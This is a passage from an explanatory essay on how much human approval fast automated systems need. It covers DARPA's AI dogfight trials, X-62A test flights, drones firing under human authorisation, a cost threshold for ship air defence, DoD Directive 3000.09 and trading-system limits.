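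The contest had all four features that favoured autonomy in games. Its simulator ran faster than real time, and its fixed rules were easy to turn into rewards. The program trained on billions of dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. It scored 213 kills against other programs and was shot down 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Learning through such losses in real aircraft would have been expensive.

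Banger had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a US Navy squadron commander still counted 15 valid gun attacks by the program and none by Banger.

The argument that followed resembled the one about AlphaStar. The program constantly received exact data about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. To compensate, they had given Banger a virtual-reality display with matching information, such as the enemy's distance and how fast the two aircraft were closing. But as in the matches against OpenAI Five, the human had to look at each reading, while the program received them all at once.

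The program won mostly with gun attacks made while the two aircraft flew towards each other. The Navy commander explains that training rules forbid these attacks because the aircraft might collide, so few pilots are in the habit of trying them. They are also hard to carry out, because the pilot has about three seconds to aim and fire while avoiding the other aircraft. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator, credited the program with "superhuman aiming ability".

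If the program succeeded only because of the training rules, pilots who practised head-on attacks could catch up. If it succeeded because of how well it aimed, they probably could not, and the tactic would resemble AlphaStar's mass of Stalkers. DARPA planned to let other pilots try to beat the program in the simulator, which might have helped show which explanation was right.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the program never turned more sharply than a real F-16 can, and that Banger survived longer in each successive fight. In the last one, Banger got through the first head-on passes by turning hard out of the plane of the fight. Five fights are too few to tell whether Banger would have started winning with more practice.

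The simulation was also unrealistic in a way that helped Banger, the human pilot. Both aircraft spent much of the last fight turning at 9 G, which makes a pilot's body feel nine times its normal weight, but Banger was in a simulator and felt none of it. The Navy commander once went home to nap after enduring 9 G for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge. The commander also thought the program managed its speed and altitude efficiently, a skill closer to judgment than to aim.

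### From the simulator to real aircraft

DARPA and the Air Force next put such programs into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Safety pilots on board could switch the program off but never had to during the dogfights. The Air Force did not disclose who won, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, so the flights are evidence that a program can fly safely in close combat but not that it can beat a human pilot.

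The safety pilots were humans on the loop, with very little time to act. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour, the two aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, and a pilot who took that long to judge whether the program was about to cause a collision would probably have been too late. The team worked up to head-on manoeuvres by flying defensive ones first. It changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. Real flights are far too scarce to replace billions of simulated fights, so developers still have to train programs mostly in simulation and then check that what the programs learned works in the air.

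Chinese military researchers have reported that their program flew a small drone in real flight and beat another that a person controlled from the ground, according to FLYING Magazine's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*. Remote control may have handicapped the person, so this is weak evidence of how the program would do against a pilot in a cockpit.

Some newer tests address the complaint about perfect information. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights in which the X-62A tracked a real jet with an infrared sensor and used the data to fly 27 intercepts. Earlier tests had given the program simulated target data. But an intercept only brings the aircraft into position to attack, which is easier than winning a dogfight against an opponent who fights back. Lockheed Martin was also advertising its own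 product. Its *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports that the company also tested a program for evading missiles, which its engineers could update within hours.

The U.S. Air Force plans to keep people in charge of weapons in combat. It is buying two types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. One of them fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026. The Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. The aircraft then carries out the firing sequence by itself, within limits the pilot has set.

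In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44 drone in flight by giving it high-level orders (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The second type of drone, the YFQ-42A, fired its first missile in November, and the Air Force has ordered both types into production (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

Here a fast controller works under slow human direction and needs approval for one action. This suits a missile fired from a distance better than a three-second gun attack. For guns, the pilot would have to authorise the attack in advance and let the program choose when to fire. DARPA had not decided how far to go in that direction. Slides by one of its managers, published by the defence industry association NDIA, describe where the human sits on the loop as "debatable".

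### Air defence and the human veto

A human veto puts a person on the loop. The weapon fires unless that person stops it in time.

Attacks on ships show why commanders may want a veto over launches instead of having to approve each one. A missile flying 5 metres above the sea stays below the horizon until it is about 28 kilometres from a radar mounted 20 metres up. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, it reaches the ship in about 93 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in about 31. If an operator takes ten seconds to judge each missile, they can approve at most nine launches against the slower missiles or three against the faster ones. The interceptors' flight time lowers those limits, and an attacker can send more missiles than the operator has time to judge.

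With a veto, the ship still defends itself against the tenth missile. It also fires at the tenth object on the radar if that object is an airliner and the operator has not got to it yet. Let *M* be the harm if a real attack gets through, *F* the harm of shooting down something innocent, and *p* the probability that the object is hostile. If there is no time to find out more and the interceptor always hits, firing does less harm on average when

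*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm and a missed attack are equally bad, the ship should fire when the object is more likely hostile than not. If a false alarm only wastes an interceptor, worth a hundredth of the damage from a real attack, even a 1% chance of an attack justifies firing. If shooting down an airliner would be ten times worse than being hit, the chance of an attack has to exceed 91%. Letting the system fire unless a human vetoes it is therefore easier to defend far out at sea in wartime than under a busy flight path.

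During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistakenly shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen.

For drones, the main problem may be the radio link. An operator can't approve an attack if the enemy is jamming the signal, so the drone has to abort or attack without approval. Letting the drone attack unless the operator vetoes it does not solve this, because jamming blocks the veto too. The drone therefore needs built-in limits, such as an area it may not leave and a time after which it must stop.

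### What the rules require

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get new instructions.

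The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that human judgment here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. Most new autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials, but supervised systems that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases from sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target objects, not people. So the directive is most permissive where approval would take too long and a false alarm is least likely to kill someone. The Air Force goes further than the directive by promising that only humans will release its new drones' weapons.

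On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, so a new version may have replaced the 2023 text. The memorandum's stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego.

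The military argument for speed is the same as Gwern's, that an enemy may not wait, but in war lives are at stake. DeMay and colleagues expect future battles to take place "at machine speeds", but they also expect AI to work with people rather than replace them.

In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could endanger American troops and their allies if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Shorter testing is a different danger from less human approval. Testing happens before a battle and doesn't slow reactions during it, so the need for fast reactions is no reason to shorten it. The pressure to do so comes from the race to field weapons before a rival does.

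Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the magazine calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

No treaty requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, though the laws of war already apply to whoever uses one. Countries have discussed these weapons for years under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, where decisions need consensus. Some organisations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds, but as of March 2026 the talks had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*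 points out that people often mix up even the existing American terms, such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

### Where a human's delay matters most

| Decision | Time available | What people do | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a trading order | Fractions of a second | Set limits and disconnect faulty systems | Money, sometimes a great deal |
| Firing a gun head-on in a dogfight | About three seconds | Could authorise the attack beforehand | Aircraft and lives |
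| Releasing a drone's missile from a distance | Usually longer | Approve the release | Lives, possibly the wrong ones |
| Defending a ship against missiles | About 30 to 90 seconds for the whole attack | Approve or veto each launch | The ship, or an innocent aircraft |

The speed penalty is decisive for trading orders and head-on gun attacks, because the opportunity is gone before a person can judge it. In ship defence, the penalty depends on the number of missiles. An operator can approve a launch against one missile without losing much, but not launches against twenty.

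Limits set in advance can replace human approval most safely in trading, because a firm can usually stop. Knight would have lost business by disconnecting its router, but it would have saved most of the $460 million. A ship whose defences shut down after a fault is still under attack, and an aircraft cannot pause in the middle of a turn. Automatic halts are therefore less useful for weapons than for trading. Limits on where a weapon may operate and what it may target are more useful, because the weapon can keep fighting within them.

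Regulators can also make every broker with market access apply similar controls, but no one has that power over opposing armies. The pressure to drop human approval is therefore stronger in war, although mistakes there are harder to undo.

A slower decision is worthwhile when a mistake is irreversible and a person can learn something useful in the extra time. Deciding whether a distant aircraft is hostile can meet both conditions if the pilot has information that the drone lacks. Decisions made before the contest starts, such as approving new software or widening a weapon's limits, can also meet them. At Knight, a second technician could have checked the eighth server the night before without delaying any trades.
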